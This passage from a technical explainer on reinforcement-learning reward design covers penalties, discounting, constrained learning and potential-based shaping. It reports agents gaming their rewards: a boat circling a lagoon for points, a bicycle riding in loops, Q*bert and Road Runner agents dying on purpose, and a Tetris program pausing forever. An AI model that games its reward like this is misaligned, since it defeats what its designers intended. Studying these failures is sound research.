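A car that reaches the flag after 100 steps at full throttle has an undiscounted return of about 90. A car that never reaches it has a return of −100 if it spends the whole episode at full throttle, about −33 if it accelerates at random, and zero if it does nothing. An untrained agent that accelerates at random would therefore do better to stand still if it reaches the flag in fewer than about a third of its episodes.

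Standing still is also a local optimum, because every small change to the policy lowers the return. Suppose the algorithm multiplies all the car's accelerations by a factor k. As long as the car doesn't reach the flag, its return is −0.1k² times the sum of the squared accelerations, so the return rises as k shrinks to zero. The car earns the 100 points only if k is large enough to get it over the hill. Below that threshold, an algorithm that follows the slope of the return reduces k, when it would need to increase k to reach the flag. Colas and colleagues conclude that the car has to find the flag before it learns to stop accelerating.

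They ran DDPG, the actor-critic algorithm that Matheron and colleagues found could deadlock, a thousand times with each of two kinds of exploration. Within 50,000 steps, it reached the flag in 22% of runs with noise added to the actions and 42% with noise added to the network's weights. The task is easy for an agent that ignores the penalty for using energy. A search procedure that didn't use the reward and was designed only to produce varied behaviour found the flag after about 3,800 steps on average, usually in its opening phase, when its policies were essentially random.

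DDPG also did significantly better when the exploration noise began strong and faded than when it stayed constant at a moderate level. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with a similar penalty for effort, fading noise made no significant difference by the end of training. The robot is rewarded for its speed on every step, so it doesn't have to find a distant goal before moving is worth the penalty.

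The step penalty in Koenig's chain kept the agent trying new actions because it would have applied to an idle agent too. An agent penalized only for acting can stand still and score zero. Designers who need the car to use little energy can add the energy penalty after it has learned to reach the flag, as with the wolf's time penalty.

### Pitfall

The Atari game Pitfall has the same structure on a much larger scale. The player runs through 255 jungle rooms that contain only 32 treasures, and many actions lose a few points. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning agents scored zero or less after up to 22 billion frames of play. They learned to stand still or to move back and forth near the start. Agents with exploration bonuses didn't score above zero either, not counting tests on a fully predictable version of the game and agents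 that learned from human demonstrations.

The maximum score in Pitfall is 112,000, so standing still is far from optimal. The agents learned to do it because they incurred small penalties thousands of times before finding a single treasure. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the same danger for a robot rewarded for finding survivors in a disaster area. If its designers also penalise damage, the robot may learn not to search, because at first it is much more likely to get damaged than to find anyone.

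The Go-Explore algorithm keeps an archive of the places it has reached and the actions that led there. It picks a place from the archive, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then takes random actions from there, adding any new places to the archive. It favours places it has seldom visited when choosing where to explore next, so a route that has lost points stays available. It uses the score only when two routes lead to the same place, to keep the better one.

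Go-Explore's results depended heavily on what counted as a new place:

| Version | How it distinguishes places | Average score in Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Shrunken images of the screen | No treasure found in 22 rooms |
| 2019 | Room number and position | 59,494 |
| 2020 | Shrunken images, with automatic adjustment | 6,954 |
| 2020 | Room number and position | 102,571 |

The later figures come from *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), which gives an average human score of 6,463. Go-Explore therefore scored slightly above the average player without knowledge of the game, and close to the maximum with that knowledge.

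Some of this success came from the simulator. During exploration, Go-Explore returned to a place by restoring a saved state of the game, which is impossible for a physical robot. It then needed a second training phase to turn its best routes into a policy that could cope with unpredictability. In the final tests, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Agent57, which appeared at about the same time, also passed the human benchmark on every Atari game, but Ecoffet and colleagues point out that it was tested under easier, mostly deterministic conditions.

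### The program that paused Tetris

In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy wrote a program that learned to play Nintendo games. It analyzed a recording of a person playing to find values in the console's memory that tended to go up, and searched for sequences of button presses that raised those values further. It wasn't a reinforcement learning agent.

The program played Tetris badly. Dropping a piece immediately earns a few points, so it stacked pieces as fast as it could and never completed a line. When the screen was almost full and the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

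The search compared possible futures by how the memory values changed. Pausing ranked best because nothing got worse in a paused game, while every future in which play continued ended in a loss. Pausing would have remained the best option for as long as the program ran. In another game, Bubble Bobble, pausing helped. When its position looked bad, the program paused for about a thousand frames, generated random futures until it found a good one, then resumed and killed three monsters.

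Unlike the car in the valley, the Tetris program had no goal left to reach by the time it stopped. Better exploration might have kept the program from filling the screen, but once the screen was full, there was no better move to find. If a designer removes the pause button, the program loses. Any action that pauses the episode without ending it has a value of zero, and a large enough penalty for losing will make that action attractive.

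### Why a late penalty is cheap

Pausing forever puts off a loss indefinitely. An agent that can only put it off for a while still gains from discounting, like the balancing robot that delays its fall. A penalty of 100 has the following effect on the return, depending on the delay:

| Delay | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| 10 steps | −34.9 | −90.4 | −99.0 |
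| 100 steps | −0.003 | −36.6 | −90.5 |
| 500 steps | 0 | −0.7 | −60.6 |

At γ = 0.99, a delay of 100 steps therefore gains the robot 63 points without making it any safer.

A terminal penalty in fact amounts to a survival bonus. If the episode ends in a penalty of P after a delay of T steps, then

$$-\gamma^T P = -P + (1-\gamma)P\,\left(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\right)$$

The right side is a fixed loss of P plus a bonus of (1 − γ)P for every step of delay. With P = 100 and γ = 0.99, the bonus is 1 per step. If each step also gives a reward of −c, delay increases the return only when c is less than (1 − γ)P. The same threshold, P = c/(1 − γ), determines whether the robot beside the stairwell should fall at once or never.

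An incentive to delay a crash is harmless or even useful in a task like balancing, where the goal is to stay up longer. It causes trouble when the designer wants to reduce the chance of a disaster. Suppose a crash carries a penalty of −100, and the robot can choose between a 20% risk of crashing immediately and a certain crash 200 steps later. At γ = 0.99, the immediate risk is worth −20 and the certain crash −13.4, so the robot chooses the certain crash.

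A small immediate reward can also outweigh a large penalty that comes much later. At γ = 0.99, one extra point now is worth more than avoiding a penalty of 100 that arrives over 458 steps later. Making the penalty ten times larger extends this delay by only about 230 steps, because the penalty's discounted value shrinks exponentially with the delay. Raising γ to 0.999 instead extends it to about 4,600 steps, though values with such a long horizon are harder to learn. Fatemi and colleagues use a separate, undiscounted estimate of risk for dead-ends, which avoids the problem.

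### Agents forget the disasters they avoid

An immediate penalty, however large, may not prevent disasters for long. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) trace this to how agents such as DQN store and reuse experience.

DQN trains its network on samples from a replay buffer of recent experiences. Early in training the agent has many accidents, so the buffer contains many examples of what leads to them. As the agent learns to avoid accidents, safe experiences replace these examples. Soon the buffer no longer has the examples that kept the value estimates for dangerous actions low, and every update for safe states also shifts those estimates. Eventually the estimate for a dangerous action rises enough that the agent tries it again, which adds new accidents to the buffer. A larger penalty doesn't interrupt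 this cycle, since the agent forgets a penalty of 1,000 in the same way as a penalty of 10.

An agent that stores a separate estimate for each state in a table doesn't have this problem, because its estimate for a dangerous action keeps the value it had after the last accident.

Lipton and colleagues built a simple game to demonstrate the cycle. The player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, and each move shifts the position left or right by 0.01, plus random noise. The reward on each step equals the position, so it is higher further up the slope, but if the player goes past either end, they fall off and the episode ends. A good policy moves right until it reaches a safe height, then turns back. DQN learned such a policy quickly, but with further training it began to always move right.

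Their remedy, which they call intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability of a disaster within the next few steps. After each accident, the algorithm stores the states that preceded it in a separate buffer and never deletes them. It trains the second network on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, however rare accidents have become. The main network then learns from a lowered target:

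$$R + \max_{a} Q(S', a) - \lambda F(S')$$

Here F(S′) is the estimated probability of disaster, and λ sets the size of the penalty for it. The formula leaves out the discount factor. The penalty applies as soon as the agent nears danger, so the agent can learn to turn back without having another accident.

Lipton and colleagues prove that this reduces reward only slightly if good policies rarely come near disaster. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, if an optimal policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, the policy learned with a perfect fear model loses at most λε in average reward per step. In tasks where the best policy is often near disaster, such as driving fast, ε is larger and the bound allows a larger loss.

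On the hill, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 episodes. When agents balancing a pole on a cart were warned only five moves before a fall, some survived for millions of steps while others kept failing, apparently because the warning came too late for them to recover. Lipton and colleagues used a warning distance of 20 moves instead. Replaying accidents more often without a fear model brought no improvement over ordinary DQN.

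The results on Atari games, where Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a disaster, were mixed. In Asteroids, the agent with intrinsic fear scored more and died less than ordinary DQN. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, DQN earned nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved rapidly. In Seaquest, it scored more than DQN but died about as often. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the game gives the agent a strong incentive to accept deaths in exchange for points.

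Intrinsic fear also subtracts λ when a disaster happens, but the experiments compare it with agents that received no extra penalty for disasters. The results therefore don't separate the benefit of remembering danger from the benefit of the penalty itself. Replaying accidents more often failed, which is some evidence that the early warning matters, but the agents that only replayed accidents didn't receive the penalty either.

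### A limit instead of a price

A designer who sets a penalty is setting a price for an accident and hoping that the price produces an acceptable number of accidents. Suppose a delivery robot can drive fast, drive carefully or stay at the depot:

| Policy | Reward per episode | Crashes per episode | Best if the penalty per crash is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 10 | 0.5 | Below 4.4 |
| Drive carefully | 8 | 0.05 | Between 4.4 and 160 |
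| Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 | Above 160 |

If the designer guesses a penalty of 3, the robot crashes in every second episode, and at 200 it never leaves the depot. The range of workable penalties in between is wide in this example, but the designer doesn't know it in advance, and it changes as the robot becomes more skilled. A beginner that earns a reward of only 2 and crashes in half its episodes even when it is careful stays at the depot at any penalty above 4. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that suitable penalties can be difficult to find and don't guarantee strict compliance.

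The alternative is to state the acceptable number directly. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form, in which the agent maximises its return J(π) while keeping its expected total cost $J_C(\pi)$ within a limit d:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

The cost here is a separate signal, such as 1 for each crash and 0 otherwise. Most methods then turn the limit back into a penalty, but one that the algorithm adjusts. The agent trains on its reward minus λ times the cost, and after each round the algorithm updates λ by

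$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\right)$$

where η is a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price, which goes up while the agent breaks the limit and can come down once the agent is safely within it.

Suppose the limit for the delivery robot is 0.1 crashes per episode, η is 1, and the robot always switches immediately to the best policy for the current λ. Starting from λ = 0, it drives fast and λ rises by 0.4 per episode. After 12 episodes λ has passed 4.4, so the robot drives carefully. It now crashes less often than the limit allows, so λ falls by 0.05 per episode, and fast driving soon becomes the best policy again. λ then hovers around 4.4 and the robot drives fast in about one episode out of nine, which gives an average of exactly 0.1 crashes and a reward of 8.2 per episode.

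If λ starts at 200 instead, the robot stays at the depot and has no crashes, so λ falls by 0.1 per episode until driving becomes worthwhile after about 400 episodes. With a fixed penalty of 200, the robot would have stayed there permanently. An adjustable penalty can therefore get a robot moving again after an excessive penalty has kept it still, provided the robot can then find a policy whose rewards outweigh its crash penalties.

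*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning generally, compares the two approaches most directly. In one experiment, the constraint had a target of 70%, and none of the fixed penalties the researchers tried hit it. Each one either violated the constraint or overshot the target and lost accuracy unnecessarily, while the learned multiplier reached the target with a wide range of step sizes. *Position* also points out that a fixed penalty is the special case in which the multiplier's step size is zero. The experiment measured accuracy rather than the return of an agent that explores, so it supports constraints in reinforcement learning only indirectly.

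*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) sets the ordinary reward to zero in robot training and describes the whole task through constraints, whose multipliers the algorithm learns. The designer chooses a threshold for each requirement instead of weighing the requirements against one another by hand.

A real agent takes time to respond when the learned multiplier λ changes, so λ keeps rising after it is high enough, the agent becomes too cautious, and λ then falls too far. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats this oscillation as a serious weakness. One remedy, borrowed from industrial control, adjusts λ according to the violation's current size, its rate of change and its accumulated total. Another adds a second penalty that grows with the square of the violation and begins to act before the agent reaches the limit. *CSPO* (2026) warns that in deep reinforcement learning this second penalty can make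 the multiplier grow rapidly and oscillate. It also notes that the method often needs careful tuning for each task, which learning the multiplier was supposed to avoid.

According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the basic method is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy in the limit of infinite data. That guarantee doesn't cover crashes during training. The penalty weight λ rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so the delivery robot has to crash to learn what leads to a crash. If its network later forgets this, λ rises again only when the crashes return. Because the limit applies to the average, it also allows occasional disasters.

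A constraint also doesn't automatically remove the advantage of delay. The standard formula for $J_C$ discounts costs at the same rate as rewards, so at γ = 0.99 a crash 100 steps away counts only 37% as much toward the limit as an immediate one. A designer who cares whether the robot crashes, but not when, has to sum the costs without discounting them.

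## Nearby rewards that keep the agent from the goal

Even without penalties, an agent may never reach its goal if it can collect a smaller reward nearby again and again.

### A loop against a distant goal

Suppose a robot can circle a loop that gives a reward of 1 every 10 steps, or walk to a goal 100 steps away that gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Both bring 0.1 per step on average, but the loop never stops paying. At γ = 0.99, circling forever is worth

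$$\gamma^9+\gamma^{19}+\gamma^{29}+\dots=\frac{\gamma^9}{1-\gamma^{10}}\approx 9.55$$

and walking to the goal is worth $10\gamma^{99}$, or about 3.70, so circling is optimal. The final reward would have to exceed about 26 to make the goal the better choice.

In general, a loop that pays r every k steps is better than a final reward of R that lies N steps away if

$$\frac{r\,\gamma^{k-1}}{1-\gamma^k} > R\,\gamma^{N-1}$$

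The last column below gives the final reward at which the two are equal.

| γ | Circling forever | Goal with a reward of 10 | Break-even final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.0003 | About 20,000 |
| 0.95 | 1.57 | 0.06 | 252 |
| 0.99 | 9.55 | 3.70 | 26 |
| 0.999 | 99.55 | 9.06 | 110 |

Lowering γ shrinks the discounted value of the distant reward, while raising γ makes the endless loop more valuable. The break-even reward reaches its minimum of 25.8 at γ ≈ 0.9895. If the goal's reward is 25 or less, no discount factor makes the goal the better choice.

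The loop has an advantage partly because reaching the goal ends the episode. If reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start instead, it could collect the final reward repeatedly, and the break-even reward would fall to 16.4 at γ = 0.99 and 10.5 at γ = 0.999. A simpler fix is to give the loop's reward only once, so that the robot gains nothing by repeating the loop.

### The boat and the bicycle

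OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average.

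According to OpenAI, this strategy scores higher than is possible by finishing the course normally, so more exploration wouldn't have sent the agent to the finish line. OpenAI had used the score as the reward because it assumed the score reflected the aim of finishing the race. Irpan mentions a sparse alternative, which is to reward the agent only for finishing in time. The loop would then earn nothing, but the agent would also have nothing to learn from until it first finished a race in time.

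OpenAI suggests training the agent on human demonstrations, asking people to judge its episodes, or training it on many racing games so that it can infer what such games usually reward. The last approach could also fail, because an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving it as harmless where the stakes are higher.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Each lap took it towards the goal and back again, so it could earn the reward for the same stretch of ground every time.

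*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal beyond the last one. Each move earns −1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100, and there is no discounting. To guide the bicycle, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each of the three rightward moves between positions. One step right and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total instead of −2. Riding straight to the goal has a return of 106, but riding back and forth forever has an infinite return.

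Discounting can make the goal optimal again here, because the final reward is large and only four moves away. At γ = 0.99, riding straight to the goal is worth about 103, and riding back and forth is worth about 51. The loop is better only when γ exceeds about 0.995.

### When early success becomes a trap

An agent can also stay with a nearby reward even when the goal is worth more. If the final reward in the robot's task were 50, the walk to the goal would be worth 18.5 at γ = 0.99, almost twice as much as the loop. But the robot finds the loop first, and what it learns from the loop makes the goal harder to find.

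The goal is 100 steps from the loop. Before training, the robot is equally likely to step towards the loop or away from it. Once it is one step away, it has a 1 in 10 chance of getting 10 steps away before it returns. If it learns to walk back to the loop from wherever it is, and takes a random step in either direction only 10% of the time, that chance drops to about 3 in a trillion.

Irpan describes a Half-Cheetah robot whose reward is its speed. In one run, it learned to move forward while lying on its back. His best guess is that the robot first fell forward during random exploration, which earned more reward than standing still, so it began to fall forward consistently. It then found that one burst of force turned the fall into a backflip, which earned slightly more. Once it was backflipping every time, learning to move along on its back was easier than learning to get up and run.

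Each stage in this account improves the return, but together they take the robot further from running upright. Irpan is guessing from the final behaviour, so the order of events is uncertain. Calling the result a trap also assumes that the robot could run faster on its feet, which seems likely.

### Potential-based shaping

Agents may never find a sparse reward, so designers add intermediate ones, a practice known as reward shaping. But an agent can often earn these without making progress. Irpan describes a robot arm that was supposed to lift a red block and stack it on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and some policies learned to tip the block over, which raises that face without lifting the block.

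DeepMind (2020) also describes the points in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, and notes that such rewards can change the optimal policy if they aren't potential-based. Potential-based shaping, which De Asis and colleagues use to correct reward shifts, adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from s to s′. The designer usually gives states closer to the goal a higher potential Φ to guide the agent. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the optimal policies stay the same even if the designer chooses Φ badly.

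Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short derivation based on adding up the shaping rewards. If an agent passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, they add

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i\left(\gamma\Phi(s_{i+1})-\Phi(s_i)\right)=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

to its return. Each state between the first and the last contributes $+\gamma^i\Phi(s_i)$ when the agent enters it and $-\gamma^i\Phi(s_i)$ when the agent leaves it, so these terms cancel. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero as N grows. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. It depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does, so it can't change the ranking of policies.

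The same sum shows what happens in a loop. An agent that returns to state s after k steps gains

$$\gamma^k\Phi(s)-\Phi(s)=-(1-\gamma^k)\,\Phi(s)$$

The shaping reward for standing still is zero without discounting but can be positive with it. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal and the robot stands still 10 steps away. At γ = 0.99, it receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 on every step, for a discounted total of 10 if it never moves. Walking to the goal also brings shaping rewards worth 10, so standing still has no advantage.

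In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still add 3 to each of the three moves to the right, but they now subtract 3 from each move back. A step forward and a step back total −2, as they did before shaping.

Klassen also gives a proof for single actions. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Shaping also lowers values under any policy by Φ(s), so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped rewards is also nearly optimal for the original ones.

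The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. The best action in every state would then have a shaped value of zero and worse actions would have negative values, so the agent could choose well by looking only at the next reward. Designers don't know the optimal values in advance but can estimate them. For a grid with a reward of −1 per step, where intended moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues set each state's potential to its distance from the goal divided by −0.8. A state 10 moves from the goal therefore had a potential of −12.5.

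A good potential helps in the same way as a well-chosen reward shift. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding these shaping rewards leads to the same updates as leaving them out and adding Φ to the agent's initial value estimates. A good potential therefore gives promising states high value estimates before the agent has reached the goal, but the agent has more to unlearn if the potential is bad.

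By the theorem, a policy that is optimal under the original rewards stays optimal after potential-based rewards are added, even if that policy is to go in a loop. Adding them to the CoastRunners score would not make circling in the lagoon any worse relative to finishing the race. The designer would have to replace the score with a reward for finishing the race, and could then use progress around the course as the potential.

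### The potential of the last state

If an episode ends, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ remains. The agent's actions determine where and when the episode ends, so this term can change which policy is best.

Grześ illustrates this with a choice between two exits. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent starts from a state with a potential of zero, so the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The worthless exit has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10. At γ = 0.99, its shaped reward is 990, compared with about 110 for the good exit.

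As with reward shifts, the remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, so that the final move removes all the potential the agent has built up. The same applies to episodes that stop at a time limit, which can happen in almost any state. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential when it occurs in the middle of another.

Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward to zero on the final move, but this isn't enough. The sum of shaping rewards then ends one state earlier and leaves $\gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_{N-1})$, so the agent may prefer an exit because the state just before it has a high potential.

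Designers can overlook the mistake because it is harmless in some tasks. In Klassen's example, the goal has a potential of 9, and shaping raises the return for riding straight there from 97 to 106. The goal is the only exit and there is no discounting, so every completed ride gains the same 9. Adding a second exit with a different potential could change the best policy. With discounting, even a single exit would give the agent a reason to arrive earlier if the exit's potential were positive, or later if it were negative.

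### Rewarding distance without getting stuck

Some rewards leave the best policy unchanged but still keep the agent from learning it. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) study tasks that give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and otherwise a penalty equal to the agent's final distance from it. Reaching the goal remains optimal because every other outcome scores lower. But if a wall stands between the agent and the goal, the agent has to move away from the goal to get around it. Every small detour increases the final distance, so the agent learns to stop at the wall.

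For episodes that fail, this reward amounts to potential-based shaping without Grześ's correction. With no discounting and Φ equal to minus the distance, the shaping rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. Grześ's correction, which sets the final potential to zero, would remove the attraction of the wall, but all failed episodes would then have the same return, however close to the goal they ended.

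Trott and colleagues keep the distance reward and add a push away from places where the agent gets stuck. Their method, Sibling Rivalry, runs the policy twice from the same start towards the same goal. Each run treats the other's final position as an "anti-goal" to avoid. A run that ends at position s, with the goal at g and the other run's final position at $\bar g$, has a reward of 1 if it succeeds and otherwise

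$$\min\left(0,\ -d(s,g)+d(s,\bar g)\right)$$

where d is the distance between two positions.

If both runs end at the same spot by the wall, 3 units from the goal, each has a reward of −3. If they end 4 units apart, one 3 units from the goal and the other 5, their rewards are 0 and −1. The algorithm normally leaves the closer run out of the update unless it reached the goal, because that run is most likely to show where the agent is getting stuck. It also keeps the closer run if the two end within a threshold ε of each other. Once one run reaches the goal, a failed partner is about as far from the anti-goal as from the goal, so its reward is about 0. The rewards therefore turn into the original sparse ones as the agent improves.

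In a maze where the agent controlled a moving point, PPO with the plain distance reward learned to use a corridor at the top and never reached the goal. With Sibling Rivalry, it found the goal in all five runs. An algorithm with goal relabelling succeeded in one run out of five, and random network distillation did not succeed in any. In a U-shaped maze with a simulated four-legged robot, PPO again failed with the plain distance reward but found the goal in all five runs with Sibling Rivalry. Agents trained with a curiosity bonus found the goal in two runs. Those trained with goal relabelling found it in three but never reached a high success rate.

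Distance rewards can also discourage an agent from acting at all. Trott and colleagues gave an agent a blank 13 × 13 grid and asked it to switch on pixels to match a picture. Early on, when it acted almost at random, switching on a pixel usually made the match worse, so it learned to leave them all off. In a Minecraft building task, an agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. Sibling Rivalry solved both problems, although agents trained with goal relabelling also learned the pixel task quickly.

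Sibling Rivalry requires control over the start and goal of each episode, so that the two runs match. Its success in the longest U-shaped mazes also depended on a carefully chosen ε, and the range of workable values shrank as distance became a worse guide to progress. A designer who doesn't know where the walls are may have to choose ε by trial and error.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use language models to write reward functions. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, because they don't have to take the potential-based form. Bonuses on every step can create a survival bias, and even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change the best route. In the corridor with two doors, a one-time bonus of just 0.2 placed three steps to the left would make the robot collect it before turning round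 and going to the far door.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that processes images and text to help construct the potential instead of the reward. Errors in the model's estimate of how close a state is to the goal don't change the optimal policy. The potential can also change during training, provided it is zero at every terminal state.

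Exploration bonuses are harder to make safe because they depend on everything the agent has already seen. An area that keeps changing at random may never become familiar, so an agent can stay there collecting bonuses. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to prevent it, all starting from random network distillation, in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards.

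One existing method gives the agent bonuses throughout the episode and subtracts them all on the last step. This preserves the optimal policy, but the final penalty must grow with episode length to make up for discounting. If the bonuses have a discounted total of 1 at γ = 0.99, the penalty is about 2.7 after 100 steps and 23,000 after 1,000. With this method, the agent's action probabilities became extreme almost immediately, and it never scored. Subtracting each bonus one step after it was given worked better, but still significantly worse than never subtracting the bonuses.

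Another method fades the bonuses out by the middle of training. Agents trained this way did well at first, then got rapidly worse as the bonuses approached zero, and never recovered. Fading out the bonuses kept the agent from gaining reward by looping, but it also removed the reward that kept the agent exploring.

Forbes and colleagues instead change a bonus only when it would alter which actions are best. If one action is worth 5 in game rewards and another is worth 4 plus 3 in bonuses, their method cuts the bonuses to just under 1, so the first action remains better. It would leave bonuses of 0.5 unchanged.

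The calculation relies on the agent's own value estimates, which are poor early in training, so the most successful version phases in the correction. Over 20 runs, it scored significantly higher than random network distillation alone (p = 0.038). This is modest evidence, since it comes from a single game and the other two versions did not improve significantly on the same baseline.

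## Agents that take penalties or lose lives to collect more reward

An agent's reward loop can include its own death, unlike the boat's loop through open water in CoastRunners. In many games, a player who dies returns to an earlier point, where the rewards have reappeared. An agent may then die on purpose because dying leads to more reward than staying alive. This agent accepts a penalty for a net gain, whereas the agent that heads for the −1 exit in the 4×3 grid is only taking the smaller of two losses.

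### The value of starting again

Suppose the agent returns to the start whenever it dies and its return keeps running. Dying brings a penalty P, followed by everything the agent can earn from the start. It is therefore the better choice if

$$-P + \gamma V(\text{start}) > V(\text{here})$$

where V(here) is the value of playing on from the present position.

For example, a game might have a coin worth 1 point that takes 10 steps to reach, followed by a long stretch with few rewards. Continuing past the coin has a discounted return of 3 at γ = 0.99. An agent that dies right after taking the coin can collect it again every 11 steps.

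| Penalty for dying | Value of dying after every coin | Value of playing on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.64 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 5.77 | 3 |
| 0.59 | 3.00 | 3 |
| 1 | −0.91 | 3 |

Without a penalty, dying is worth 5.64 more than playing on, but a penalty of 0.59 removes the incentive to die. The agent incurs the penalty in every cycle, so each point of penalty lowers the value of the loop by about 9.6 points. The break-even penalty also depends on how well the agent plays the rest of the game. If it plays so badly that playing on is worth nothing, the penalty has to exceed 0.90.

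If the return stops at death, the agent has no incentive to die, even without a penalty. Dying is then worth −P, which is at most zero, while playing on is worth 3. *Deep SPI* (2025) notes that an episodic task can be defined so that terminal states lead straight back to the start, but that practical code usually discards the rewards that follow. A flag named "done" marks where the learning algorithm should discard them. Deliberate death can therefore be the best policy or a pointless one in the same game, depending on when the code sets this flag.

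*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) argues against counting game points past "game over", because an agent could then find a reward near the beginning, end the game deliberately and repeat this forever.

### Trading lives for points in Q*bert

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player jumps between platforms while enemies chase them. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents for the game using an evolution strategy, a method that doesn't estimate values or discount rewards. In each round, the method made 798 randomly altered copies of a policy network, played one episode with each, and combined the 50 highest-scoring copies into the next network.

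One agent collected some points at the beginning and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it, then jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it repeated this cycle over and over.

Here, the agent lost one life with each death, but the game didn't restart. The points it earned replaced that life and stayed on its score. The agent could repeat this cycle because an episode covered all of its lives, up to a limit of 25,000 steps. Chrabaszcz and colleagues chose this setting so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. If the episode had ended with the first death, the agent would have earned points for at most one enemy by jumping off.

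The cycle was probably not the highest-scoring policy. Another Q\*bert agent trained with the same method completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers couldn't explain, the platforms began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million. However, that policy scored low in 22 of 30 test episodes. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also report that training often stayed at local optima for long periods, so an agent could easily settle on trading lives without finding anything better.

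### Dying to avoid level 2 in Road Runner

In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and earns points for eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a known exploit in which the agent kills itself at a precise moment in level 1. It then has to repeat part of the level, where it earns more points than it would in level 2.

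Level 2 takes a long time to master, so the value of playing on is low for an agent that has hardly practised it. By dying, the agent also misses the practice that would raise this value. Saunders and colleagues call the exploit a local optimum that would never trap a human player. The wolf that ran into boulders was in a similar position, except that the wolf only limited its losses by dying, while the Road Runner agent gains points from each death.

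They used the game to test ways of preventing disasters, and counted every death on level 1 as a disaster. The first method gave the agent a huge penalty for dying but didn't prevent it from dying. The penalty exceeded the best score of any unsupervised agent by 15,000, so no reward collected after a death could make up for it. The agent died far less often than one without supervision, but its death rate didn't appear to be falling to zero. At random times, it got stuck with a policy that made it die quickly and incur large penalties.

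The restart condition can't explain those deaths, because they lowered the return. A likely cause is forgetting, which Lipton and colleagues found in DQN, but Saunders and colleagues tested this explanation only in Pong. They treated moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen as a disaster and counted how often a trained agent attempted it. The agent made 0.012 attempts per episode while the network was still learning, 0.003 after they switched learning off, and none when it also stopped choosing actions at random. During training, the probability of a forbidden move had fluctuated between one in a billion and three in ten.

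The second method blocked dangerous actions as well as penalizing them. A person watched the agent for about four and a half hours. Whenever it tried a dangerous action, the person substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. Saunders and colleagues then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over the job.

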